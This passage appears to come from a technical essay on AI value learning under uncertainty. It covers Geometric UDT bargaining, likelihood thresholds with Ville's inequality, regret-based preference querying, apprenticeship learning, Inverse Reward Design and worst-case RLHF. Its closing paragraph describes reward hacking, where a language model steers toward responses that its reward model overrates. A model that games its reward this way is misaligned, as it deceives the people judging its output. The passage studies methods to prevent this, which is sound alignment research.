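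In the puppies example, an agent that updates makes what people value, so the fallback is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Making rainbows everywhere would add 100 under the first and subtract 90 under the second, so the parties would not agree to it. No policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses. If each utility function gives even slightly more weight to its own world than to the other, every other policy scores lower than the fallback under at least one hypothesis, so the agent makes what people value. If the functions weight both worlds equally, making what people don't value scores the same as the fallback, and the rule doesn't favor either policy.

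Bargaining makes a difference when both sides can gain. Suppose both utility functions are fully nosy, and dividing a universe between puppies and rainbows gives each function 70 per cent of the value it would get from having the whole universe. Dividing both worlds is then worth 140 to rainbow-lovers and 126 to puppy-lovers, compared with 100 and 90 under the fallback. The product of the gains is 40 × 36 = 1,440, and no other policy gives a higher product. UDT with a 90 per cent prior on rainbows would still make rainbows everywhere, because that has an expected value of 180, compared with about 139 for dividing both worlds.

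But puppy-lovers get only 63 of their 126 units in the world they live in, where the fallback would have given them 90. The other 63 come from another world, which may not exist. Puppy-lovers should accept this exchange if their values really are nosy, but they lose 27 units if the designer has mistakenly modelled their values as nosy.

Since no other policy is better under every hypothesis, the policy that Geometric UDT chooses also maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as opposed to the agent's actual, "honest" prior. Critch and Russell's theorem also describes such policies by weights that shift with the evidence, but it does not specify the starting weights, which Geometric UDT determines by bargaining.

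### Objections in the comments

One commenter thought making rainbows everywhere was the right answer. They argued that if neither utility function depends on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would follow if even odds were the best description of what people want. But he meant the odds to describe uncertainty about people's true values, and he was looking for a policy that is good for those values whatever they are. The commenter replied that nosiness makes the two cases equivalent again.

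Demski answered that people know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, even if they do not know what those values are. This is true compared with an ordinary agent that updates, but not compared with making rainbows everywhere, which is worth 200 to rainbow-lovers, twice what they get from Geometric UDT. The better argument for his rule is that it never leaves puppy-lovers with nothing. He noted that Knightian uncertainty about values could justify such a preference, but he was not making that argument.

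Another commenter suggested a simpler fix, which is to have the AI aim to act in this world on the values it observes in this world, whether or not its policy is right across all possible worlds. The AI's own goal would then no longer be nosy, so it would have no reason to ignore the evidence. But the AI would also disregard any nosy values that people really have.

Demski himself raised a problem with opposed hypotheses. As with v and −v under Taylor's rule, a policy that does no worse than the fallback under either hypothesis must score the same as the fallback under both, and these two gains of zero make the product zero. A policy that adds 10 units under each of three other hypotheses then scores 10 × 10 × 10 × 0 × 0, the same as the fallback. If every hypothesis has its negative in the set, which he expects to be common with machine learning, no policy beats the fallback under every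 hypothesis. He suggests requiring agreement only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values.

An agent that uses Geometric UDT can fall back on ordinary updating and keep learning where Taylor's agent may have to shut down, but it then has no guarantee that its actions are harmless.

A commenter also pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the puppies example, a policy of making nothing loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other, so it would win with a product of 9,000. The remedy, standard in Nash bargaining, is to consider only policies that produce no loss under any hypothesis. The variant with probabilities as powers does not favour improbable hypotheses when the gains are smaller than 1, though the same commenter feared it would. Changing the units of a utility function multiplies every policy's product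 by the same constant, so the choice stays the same.

### Why the fallback is not a status quo baseline

Geometric UDT guarantees in advance that no hypothesis does worse than it would under an agent that updates in the ordinary way. The baseline is what happens if people switch on a different AI, not the status quo, and that AI may already be harmful according to some hypothesis.

In the example with payoffs of 5, −4 and 2, an agent that updates from even prior odds follows the observation, which scores 2.75 on each candidate. Geometric UDT does the same. With a prior of 0.9 for v₁, the updating agent chooses x₁ whatever it sees, as it did with the earlier payoffs, so the fallback scores 5 on v₁ and −4 on v₂. No policy scores higher than 5 on v₁, so no bargain can improve on the fallback for both candidates, and Geometric UDT keeps it. If v₂ is correct, people end up 4 units worse off than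 if they had never switched the agent on.

Thompson sampling is a milder fallback because it sometimes acts on v₂. It scores about 4.2 on v₁ and −2.2 on v₂. Bargaining from this fallback without the probability weights raises the scores to about 4.45 and −0.7, but the v₂ score is still lower than under shutdown.

A designer could keep the product of gains and use shutdown as the fallback. With the payoffs of 5, −4 and 2, such an agent would follow the observation under any prior, as the minimax agent does when it chooses its policy in advance. Unlike the minimax agent's choices, its choices would not depend on the units of utility. In the earlier table where the robot could file the originals and shred the copies, filing has a product of 8 × 2 = 16 and boxing has 3 × 3 = 9. Multiplying the "keep" column by 4 changes these to 64 and 36, so the robot still files the papers. But after o₁, the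 people with v₂ would still lose 4 units.

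## Discarding candidates that the evidence makes unlikely

An agent that chooses its policy in advance keeps every candidate in V to the end. A second solution is to use the evidence to discard unlikely candidates and apply the minimax rule to the rest. The evidence includes what is already in O, so the agent can use facts that conditioning would have cancelled. In exchange, the designer accepts a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

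The designer sets a threshold k and removes any candidate under which the evidence is less than 1/k times as probable as under the best-fitting one:

$$V_k(O) = \Big\{\, v \in V \;:\; P(O; v) \,\ge\, \tfrac{1}{k}\, \max_{v' \in V} P(O; v') \,\Big\}$$

The agent then picks the policy whose lowest score across the candidate utility functions in V_k(O) is highest. Shutdown still scores zero on every remaining candidate, so the chosen policy scores at least zero on the correct utility function, as long as the agent has not discarded it.

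### A lead of five

Take the payoffs of 5 for the right outcome, −4 for the wrong one and 2 for the compromise, with independent observations that are right three times in four. Each o₁ is three times as probable under v₁ as under v₂, and the reverse holds for each o₂. If the agent has seen one observation n more times than the other, the candidate it favors therefore leads by a likelihood ratio of 3ⁿ. With a threshold of 100, the agent needs a lead of five observations, because 3⁴ is only 81 and 3⁵ is 243. It compromises until one candidate has that lead, then discards the other.

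Suppose v₂ is correct, and let q be the chance that v₁ ever gets one observation ahead. The first observation is wrong with probability 0.25, which puts v₁ ahead. Otherwise v₁ falls one behind and must gain two steps, which happens with probability q². So q = 0.25 + 0.75q², which gives q = 1/3. The other solution, q = 1, doesn't apply because the lead drifts towards v₂. The agent discards v₂ if v₁ ever gets five ahead, which requires gaining a step five times and so has probability (1/3)⁵ = 1/243. If v₁ is correct, its lead grows by an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per observation, so it takes ten observations on average to reach five.

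An agent that can wait until it has discarded one candidate before making its single choice will discard the true one about once in 244 times. Its average score is about 4.96 whichever candidate is true, compared with 2.75 if it follows a single observation. But people with v₂ still lose 4 if the evidence happens to give v₁ a lead of five observations.

The method also fixes two odd behaviors of conditioning. After ten observations of o₁ in O, the conditioned agent still compromised, and after one more observation it followed only that one. An agent with a threshold of 100 discards v₂ after the ten observations, and a single o₂ only cuts o₁'s lead to nine.

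### Ville's inequality

The bound holds for observations of any kind. Let v* be the correct candidate and v a rival, and let

$$L_t = \frac{P(o_1, \dots, o_t;\, v)}{P(o_1, \dots, o_t;\, v^*)}$$

Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, implies that

$$P\big(L_t \ge k \text{ for some } t;\; v^*\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}$$

The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair games. In the example, it triples with probability 0.25 and falls to a third with probability 0.75, so on average it stays the same. If the gambler stops on reaching k, his average holding can't exceed 1, so the probability that he ever reaches k is at most 1/k. This bound holds however many observations the agent makes, so the agent can check the ratio after each one and act at any time.

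A stricter threshold delays learning, though not by much when the observations are good:

| Threshold | Lead needed | Chance of ever discarding the correct candidate | Average number of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 27 | 6 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 in 243 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 19,683 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 | 1 in 1,594,323 | 26 |

Weak evidence requires more observations. If each observation is right 55 per cent of the time, a threshold of 100 means a lead of 23, which takes 230 observations on average.

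A long list of candidates needs a different comparison. With a thousand candidates, the correct one has 999 rivals, each with up to a 1 per cent chance of overtaking it by a factor of 100. Adding those chances gives no guarantee, because the total can exceed 100 per cent. The designer can instead compare each candidate's likelihood with a weighted average of all the candidates' likelihoods. The ratio of that average to the correct candidate's likelihood is also a fair game that starts at 1, so the 1 per cent bound applies again. With equal weights, a lone rival that fits well must now make the evidence about 100,000 times as probable as another candidate does before that candidate is discarded. At 75 per cent accuracy, this requires a lead of 11, which takes 22 observations on average. The bound holds whatever the weights are, even though they look like a prior.

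### Maximum-likelihood updating

Economists use the same idea for sets of priors. The strict version, maximum-likelihood updating, keeps only the priors that made the evidence most probable. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1993. Under this rule, Taylor's agent would discard a candidate after one observation, and would be wrong to do so one time in four. The looser version keeps every prior whose likelihood is at least α times the highest. A threshold of 100 corresponds to α = 1/100.

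Heyen (2017) shows in *Ambiguity Aversion under Maximum Likelihood Updating* that a loose threshold can make a cautious person bolder than a Bayesian. Two urns each hold one white ball, one black ball and a third that could be either colour. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in the first urn, and nobody knows how it was decided in the second. A person who judges bets by their worst case starts with every possible prior for the second urn. She puts the chance of drawing black at one half for the first urn and one third for the second, so she prefers to bet on the first.

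She then sees one black ball come from each urn and applies α = 4/5. She now puts the chance of black at 0.56 for the first urn and at least 0.58 for the second, so she prefers the second urn, which she knows less about. A Bayesian who began with even odds for both would put each at 0.56. The test removed the even prior because it gave a black ball a probability of 0.5, below the cut-off of 0.53.

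The agent with a threshold of 100 can be too bold in a similar way. At a lead of five, a Bayesian who started at 50/50 still gives v₂ a probability of 1/244. If the wrong outcome lost more than 727 units, the Bayesian would go on compromising, but the minimax agent has discarded v₂ and would choose x₁ however large the loss. The designer has to raise the threshold as the possible loss grows. With two candidates, if the worst possible loss is M units, discarding the correct one causes an average loss of at most M/k.

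In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) repeat the test after every observation, so a discarded theory can come back. If v₂ is correct and v₁ reaches a lead of five by chance, the lead falls back to four after two more observations on average, and the agent reinstates v₂. Reinstating v₂ helps if the agent can undo what it did while v₂ was discarded.

Their model also covers influences that the learner doesn't understand. In one example, each urn holds five balls. A coin toss at the start sets the colour of one ball, which is the same in every urn. Before every draw, a new administrator chooses the other four, with at least one of each colour. The learner wants to know the colour of the fixed ball, and each of her theories includes a guess about every past urn. If 60 per cent of a long run of draws are black, she becomes sure that the fixed ball is black. She still doesn't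 know the chance that the next draw will be black, which could be anything from 40 to 80 per cent.

But a white fixed ball would also produce 60 per cent black draws if every administrator put in three black balls. Her test rejects this explanation because a black fixed ball fits better when she can choose the best-fitting composition for each urn after seeing the draw. Even if the explanation is true, she is almost certain to discard it in the long run. Ville's inequality doesn't limit this risk, because it requires the rival explanation's predictions to be fixed before each draw. An owner whose behaviour is consistently biased for a reason nobody has modelled could mislead the robot in the same way.

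### When every model fits badly

The tests so far compare candidates with one another, so they never reveal that all of them are wrong. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, the economist Giacomo Lanzani describes an agent that becomes more cautious when its models explain the past badly. For each model q, it considers distorted versions p and looks for the worst one, with a penalty for distance from q. It values an action at

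$$\sum_q \mu(q)\, \min_{p}\Big(\mathbb{E}_p[u] + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} R(p \,\|\, q)\Big)$$

where μ(q) is the agent's probability for q, R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is its concern about being wrong. (Lanzani writes an integral, which allows infinitely many models.) At λ near zero the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. As λ grows, it approaches the worst outcome that q allows.

The agent adjusts its concern, λ, to the evidence. After t observations, it sets λ to (1/ct) log(L₁/L₀), where L₁ is the likelihood of the best unrestricted explanation, L₀ is the likelihood of the agent's own best model, and c is a constant.

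Suppose an agent's only model says that an observation is right 75 per cent of the time, but it is actually right half the time. The agent knows its own payoffs and sees them, and it chooses between following the observation and compromising. Following yields 5 if the observation is right and −4 if it is wrong, for a true average of 0.5, while compromising yields 2. A Bayesian with this one model expects 2.75 from following, so it keeps following forever. Lanzani's agent stops following once λ exceeds 0.088. If it kept following with c = 1, λ would settle near 0.14.

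While it compromises, it has no new failures to explain, so the average falls and it eventually tries following again. With c = 1, it follows about 61 per cent of the time. With c = 0.1, it follows about 6 per cent of the time and averages 1.9. Lanzani finds such cycles more generally and applies them to monetary policy, where central banks alternate between cautious and aggressive phases.

Lanzani proves that with a small enough c, the agent's long-run average payoff comes within any chosen margin of what it could have secured against every possible outcome. The same rule loses almost nothing when a model is nearly right, apart from losses that a Bayesian could also suffer by never trying a better action. Both results depend on dividing by t. If the agent divides by the square root of t, small imperfections eventually push it to the worst case. If it divides by something that grows faster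 than t, it behaves like a Bayesian in the long run and can stay stuck with a bad model. An earlier version of the paper, Lanzani (2022), shows that when the models do include the truth, the agent's concern, however demanding, does not affect where its behaviour settles.

Taylor's agent could use only part of this. Lanzani's agent has one known utility function and many rounds to recover its losses, whereas a value learner doesn't know which utility function its results should satisfy. The value learner can check how well its candidate utility functions predict what people do, and shut down if they all predict badly. This would reveal that a utility function is missing from V only if that function made people behave in a way that no candidate predicts.

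### Choosing what to ask

So far the agent has waited for evidence, but it could also ask. As with watching the owner, a robot that minimises its largest regret has a reason to ask about the papers, but the minimax robot doesn't.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use regret to decide what to ask about a reward function known only within bounds. For a policy f, a possible reward function r and the set 𝓡 of all reward functions still possible, the largest regret is

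$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\, \max_{g}\, \big(V_r(g) - V_r(f)\big)$$

where V_r(g) is the value of policy g under r. The agent finds the policy that makes this as small as possible. It also finds the reward function and rival policy that would embarrass this policy most, which show where its ignorance is most expensive. It then asks a yes-or-no question about one reward, such as "Is this worth at least b?". People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so the agent can present the question as a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery.

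Suppose the robot knows only that throwing the papers out is worth between −20 and 12, while using the box is worth 3. If it may not choose at random, it uses the box, and its largest possible regret is 9. A better option is to ask whether throwing them out is worth at least 3. The robot then throws them out if she says yes and uses the box if she says no, without needing to know exactly how much she would mind. Asking whether throwing them out is worth at least −10 is less useful, because after a yes the largest possible regret is still 9.

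In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, this method produced near-optimal policies without determining every reward precisely. They prefer minimising regret to the minimax rule, which they consider too conservative. But a policy that minimises regret can still score lower than shutdown under a candidate utility function.

The designer can avoid this by using regret to choose the questions and a stricter rule to choose the actions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, takes this approach. The robot in the paper sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It does not change features in the last group unless the user says it may.

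In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two slower routes each involve moving a different box, which may hold something fragile, and the slowest route avoids the carpet and both boxes. All but the quickest route also require opening a door. No best route changes a third box or a second door, whatever the user permits, so the robot doesn't ask about them. To find the four relevant features (the carpet, the two boxes and the first door), the robot considers which route would be best if various subsets of them had to stay unchanged, and a shortcut lets it skip 11 of the 16 subsets.

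Suppose the user has already allowed the door, and the four routes are worth 10, 8, 7 and 5, from quickest to slowest. The robot already has a safe route worth 5 and may ask about one more feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user says no but would have allowed it to move the first box, for a regret of 8 − 5 = 3. If it asks about either box, it could miss the carpet route, for a regret of 10 − 5 = 5, so it asks about the carpet.

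When no policy is known to be safe yet, the method in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, also by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

This rule is stricter than Taylor's, since it forbids a change to a locked feature even when other benefits would outweigh it. It also assumes that the user's answers are always right, so the robot can rule out candidates with certainty. If the user answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time, a single answer gives a likelihood ratio of 99, just short of a threshold of 100. A second independent answer would raise the ratio to 9,801. But a user who misunderstood the question the first time may make the same mistake when asked again.

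### When the likelihoods are wrong

The stated failure probability is only as accurate as the likelihoods. Suppose the designer believes that the observations are right 75 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 65 per cent. The probability that the wrong candidate gains a lead of five is then (0.35/0.65)⁵, or about 4.5 per cent, which is eleven times the intended risk. If the observations carry no information, the wrong candidate is certain to gain a lead of five at some point. The likelihoods can also mislead when observations share a cause. If one bad mood determines everything the owner does for a week, five wrong observations from that week are counted as five separate pieces of evidence when they should count as one.

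If the designer knows only that the accuracy is between 65 and 85 per cent, the agent can again use 65 per cent, this time for every ratio. Ville's bound then holds for any accuracy in that range. The lead needed rises from five to eight, and at a true accuracy of 75 per cent the agent takes 16 observations on average instead of ten.

Small errors in the designer's model are dangerous when O is large. Suppose O contains 10,000 facts that have nothing to do with what people want, and the model makes each one 0.1 per cent too probable under v₁ relative to v₂. Multiplied together, these errors favour v₁ by a factor of about 22,000, and the agent discards v₂ without any evidence against it. The conditional guarantee required O to contain everything people know, but this method works best with a short list of observations whose probabilities the designer understands.

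Evidence from human behaviour raises a deeper difficulty, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). To predict behaviour from a reward function R, an observer also needs a planner, p, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). But any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. If the observer allows every planner, each reward function can explain the behaviour equally well, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1.

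Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this. A perfectly rational planner rewarded for doing exactly what the person did explains all of the person's behaviour. So does a perfectly perverse planner, which always does the worst thing available, with the same reward multiplied by −1. Both explanations are about as simple as a description of the behaviour itself. The true explanation must include human values and biases, so it may well be more complicated. The second explanation is especially damaging for a minimax agent, because if V contains both v and −v and the evidence can discard neither, no policy scores above zero on both.

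The household robot faces a smaller version of this problem. It takes reading as a sign that the owner needs her papers, but some people leaf through old papers because they are about to throw them out. If she is one of them, she reads with probability 0.9 when "clear" is correct and 0.1 when "keep" is, so each afternoon's evidence usually favors the wrong candidate.

People work out one another's wants from behaviour every day, but they rely on shared assumptions, for example that someone who curses after dropping a glass didn't mean to drop it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an agent needs such assumptions as well as the data, and they call them normative because observation alone can't establish them. Regan and Boutilier make one explicitly when they allow behaviour to narrow the set of reward functions only on the assumption that the user acts optimally.

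Another reply is that psychology and neuroscience restrict the possible planners. Nobody believes that people systematically choose what they like least, so we can discard the perverse planner. This evidence helps a good deal with extreme cases but less with ordinary ones, where one plausible account treats a habit as a preference and another treats it as a weakness. Someone who smokes and says she wants to stop fits both accounts, and a brain scan would not settle which part of her brain represents what she really wants.

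Asking the person what she wants still requires an assumption about how her behaviour relates to her utility function, because her answer is also behaviour. The designer can assume that sincere answers are right 99 per cent of the time, which is much more plausible than assuming that every action is rational. If the assumption is true, discarding candidates works as calculated, but the 1 per cent failure probability does not include the chance that the assumption is false.

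## Worst-case reward learning relative to a reference policy

An agent that has discarded the unlikely candidates still compares its policies with shutdown. Machine-learning researchers arrived at almost the same rule with a different baseline. They use a reference policy, a known way of acting such as a human demonstrator's, and the agent chooses

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \big(J(\pi; r) - J(\mu; r)\big)$$

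Here r is a reward function, which rates each step the agent takes or its whole course of action. J(π; r) is the expected total reward of policy π under r, μ is the reference policy, and 𝓡 is the set of reward functions that may be correct. Copying μ scores zero under every r, so by the same argument as for shutdown, the chosen policy does at least as well as μ under every r in the set.

A demonstrator is often the more practical baseline. A car in the fast lane can't just switch itself off, and a designer can estimate how well a demonstrator does from recordings, without predicting what people would do if the agent didn't exist. But the guarantee is only as good as the reference. Suppose the household robot's reference is a careless cleaner who throws such piles out half the time and otherwise leaves them, which scores 6 on "clear" and −10 on "keep". The robot gets the highest minimum gain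 by tossing a coin between throwing the papers out and boxing them, which beats the cleaner by 1.5 units on both candidates. An owner who needs her papers then expects to lose 8.5 units compared with shutdown. Always using the box would be safe for her, but the rule rejects it because it is 3 units worse than the cleaner on "clear".

If the cleaner always boxes the papers, the robot does too, because every alternative scores worse than boxing under the "keep" candidate. The robot learns a sensible habit this way without finding out which candidate is correct.

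### Apprenticeship learning as a game

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) applies this rule to an apprentice that watches an expert but doesn't know the reward function. The paper assumes that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed. The apprentice doesn't know the weights w, but they are nonnegative and sum to 1. The designer must therefore define each feature so that a higher value is better.

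A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its feature totals, F(π), in which later steps count for less. The apprentice looks for the mixture of policies ψ that achieves

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\; \min_{w}\; w \cdot \big(F(\psi) - F(\pi_E)\big)$$

where π_E is the expert's policy. The lowest value occurs when w puts all its weight on the feature where the apprentice does worst relative to the expert. So the apprentice maximises its smallest gain on any feature.

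Syed and Schapire treat this as a game against an environment that picks the weights. The apprentice can match an expert who randomises, even though it mixes only deterministic policies, because von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the environment to move first without changing the game's value, v*. Once the weights are fixed, the best policy for them does at least as well as the expert, so v* is never negative.

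Their algorithm finds the mixture in rounds:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Compute the best policy for the current weights.
3. Compare its feature totals with the expert's, and cut the weights most for the features on which it does best.
4. Return to step 2 with the new weights, so that the next policy attends to whatever the last one neglected.
5. After the final round, pick one of the policies at random and follow it from then on.

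The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 1,000 triples it. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the apprentice's value has only a small, stated probability of falling below V(π_E) + v* − ε, where ε is the error the designer will tolerate.

If no set of weights reproduces the true reward exactly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error. Let ε_R be the largest error in any state under the best-fitting weights, and let γ be the discount factor, so that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The total error can reach ε_R/(1 − γ) for the apprentice and the same for the expert, so the apprentice could fall a further 2ε_R/(1 − γ) behind. With ε_R = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 2 units on a scale from −10 to 10. A feature missing from the list can cause a large error. For example, an apprentice judged only on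 speed and collisions may brake so sharply that its passengers feel ill, while one that copied every movement of the expert would have kept the ride smooth.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulator where a car drives through traffic on a three-lane highway. The features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They compared the method with an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the expert's feature totals and therefore performs about as well as the expert, even when the expert drives badly.

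| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's apprentice | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's apprentice | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's apprentice | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's apprentice | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert tried to hit other cars, and the apprentice could improve on every feature at once. The fast expert already drove at top speed, so no apprentice could drive faster and v* was zero. The apprentice had to match that speed in case speed was all that mattered. The rule required only that the apprentice have no more collisions than the expert, but it had fewer than half as many.

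These improvements come from the feature signs that the designer supplied. The algorithm uses the demonstrations only to estimate the baseline, so the set of possible weights never shrinks. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. But if every feature has its negative in the list, any gain on one is a loss on the other, v* is zero, and the apprentice can only mimic the expert. This is the same deadlock that v and −v cause under Taylor's rule, except that Taylor's agent falls back on shutdown instead of imitation.

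### Reference points in Inverse Reward Design

The algorithm also works without an expert, by comparing the apprentice with zero on every feature. In the simulator, the resulting car drove at medium speed and hit nothing. But this result depends on how the designer numbered the features. A step scored ½ without a collision and 0 with one, and staying on the road was scored the same way. Medium speed scored ¾ and top speed 1. A fast car that touches another car in a fifth of the steps averages 0.4 on collisions, while the careful car's lowest score is 0.5, so the worst-case rule ranks the careful car higher. Adding ½ to both safety features doesn't change anyone's preferences, but it raises the fast car's lowest score to 0.9 and the careful car's to only 0.75, so the rule now ranks the fast car higher. With an expert as the reference, the added ½ cancels because it raises the expert's and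 the apprentice's scores equally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem with the robot that treats Alice's reward function as evidence. The robot infers a distribution over the true reward, draws a sample of possible weights, and chooses the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. They point out that if the designer shifts all the features so that one action scores zero, the robot will choose that action unless the alternative is better under every sampled weight. Shifting them so that the alternative scores zero makes the alternative the default instead.

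They compared three reference points:

- The robot's starting state scores zero. When the samples disagree widely, the robot tries to stay where it is, which resembles Taylor's shutdown baseline.
- The average features from the training environment score zero. The robot then tries to encounter the same mix of terrain that it would have met in training.
- Each sampled reward function is measured against the total reward available from all routes, so the robot looks for a route that compares well with its other options.

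The training average worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

The robot also has to decide whether to find the worst reward function for a whole route or for each step separately. Suppose one sample gives mud −4 and gravel 0, another gives mud 0 and gravel −4, and the short route crosses one square of each. The route scores −4 under either sample, but −8 if the robot takes the worst value on each square. If a detour scores −6, a robot that judges whole routes takes the short route, while one that judges each step takes the detour. Judging each step was considerably more robust in their tests, probably because they used few samples. To protect a whole route, a single sample has to penalise every dangerous terrain, whereas judging each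 step only requires that each dangerous terrain be penalised in at least one sample.

The main experiments used grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. A robot that took Alice's reward literally could drive through the lava, while the risk-averse one went round it. Another version had two sensors that agreed on everything in training. At test time, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target, and the risk-averse robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

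In harder versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers per square, with no indicator for lava. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. Every method did worse when her reward used the output of a terrain classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot went wrong because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for a target. The risk-averse robot had to solve a harder inference problem because the classifier's output was not a linear function of the 50 numbers. It had to find a linear reward that matched the training behaviour and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

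Unlike Syed and Schapire's apprentice, this robot learns about the reward from evidence, and it falls back on the reference policy where the evidence leaves the reward uncertain. It therefore avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the paper's example of a giant pot of gold, as well as those that are bad. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that the correct reward will be among the samples. If a kind of reward function has a posterior probability of 1 per cent, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60 per cent of the time. A reward function outside the set of possibilities can't be sampled at all. For instance, if the robot represented terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what Alice wants.

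### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models usually learn a reward function from comparisons, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to score highly on it. The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model:

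$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference in their rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict that people will choose the first response 73 per cent of the time, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. However many comparisons people make, an agent can't determine whether a constant has been added to every reward, so it can learn that one response is better than another but not whether either is good.

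*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) combines human comparisons with worst-case planning. It models the reward as a weighted sum of known features, finds the best-fitting weights, draws a confidence region around them, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward relative to a reference response. In the paper's example, one response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second feature's weight but not the first's, because the first feature adds the same amount to both rewards. Without a reference, this unknown weight can make the bound on the agent's loss arbitrarily large. Using the second response as the reference cancels the weight.

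In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend this to more general reward functions, which may score a whole sequence of actions. Their set 𝓡 contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the highest. This is the likelihood threshold of the previous section with k = e^ζ. They then apply the formula at the start of this section and recommend using the behaviour in the data as the reference policy.

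Suppose people have compared response A with response B 10,000 times and preferred A 73 per cent of the time. They have compared a third response, C, with B only once, and preferred C. The best-fitting reward for C is as high as the designer's limits allow, so an agent that maximises the best-fitting reward chooses C. With a threshold of 100, C could be up to 4.6 units worse than B, while A is at least 0.93 units better than B. The cautious agent, with B as its reference, therefore chooses A. If C had won 20 out of 20 comparisons with B, it would be at least 1.3 units better than B, and the cautious agent would choose C.

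Zhu and colleagues prove that the difference can persist however much data there is. They construct a case with four actions in which an agent that trusts the best fit loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons, while the cautious agent's loss shrinks towards zero. Zhan and colleagues bound the loss relative to any target policy π_tar:

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - J(\hat{\pi}; r^*) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{c\, C^2 \kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}$$

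Here r* is the true reward, N is the number of comparisons, δ is the permitted probability of failure, 𝒩 measures how many reward functions the designer allows, and c is a constant. κ is about 5 if rewards span 1 unit and about 150 if they span 5. It grows with the span because people nearly always choose the same way when rewards differ widely, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference.

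C measures coverage by comparing how wrong a reward function could be about the target's advantage over the reference with how wrong it typically is about the pairs in the data. If the data contain nothing like the target, C can be infinite, and the bound then gives no guarantee for that policy. C is zero when the target is the reference itself, so the agent does at least as well as the behaviour in the data, with probability 1 − δ.

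Coverage is hard to achieve when people judge long sequences. If the target policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 actions as the policy that generated the data, it can be about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step well isn't always enough, even with unlimited comparisons.

All of this assumes that the true reward is one of those the designer allows. If it isn't, more data can make matters worse, because the set shrinks around whichever wrong reward function fits best. Suppose people care about accuracy but the features record only length and tone. If accurate answers in the data also tend to be long, a million comparisons will shrink the set around a reward function that favors length.

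### Reward ensembles for language models

Searching every reward function that fits the data is impractical for a large neural network. Zhan and colleagues describe their planning step as computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty. Zhu and colleagues note that developers already use a rough substitute when they penalise a language model for moving far from its initial version.

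Worst-case reward learning aims to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model produces responses that the reward model scores highly but people judge to be poor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail, because training steers the language model toward the responses that the reward model overrates. For example, suppose 100 responses are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response is then overrated by about 2.5 on average.

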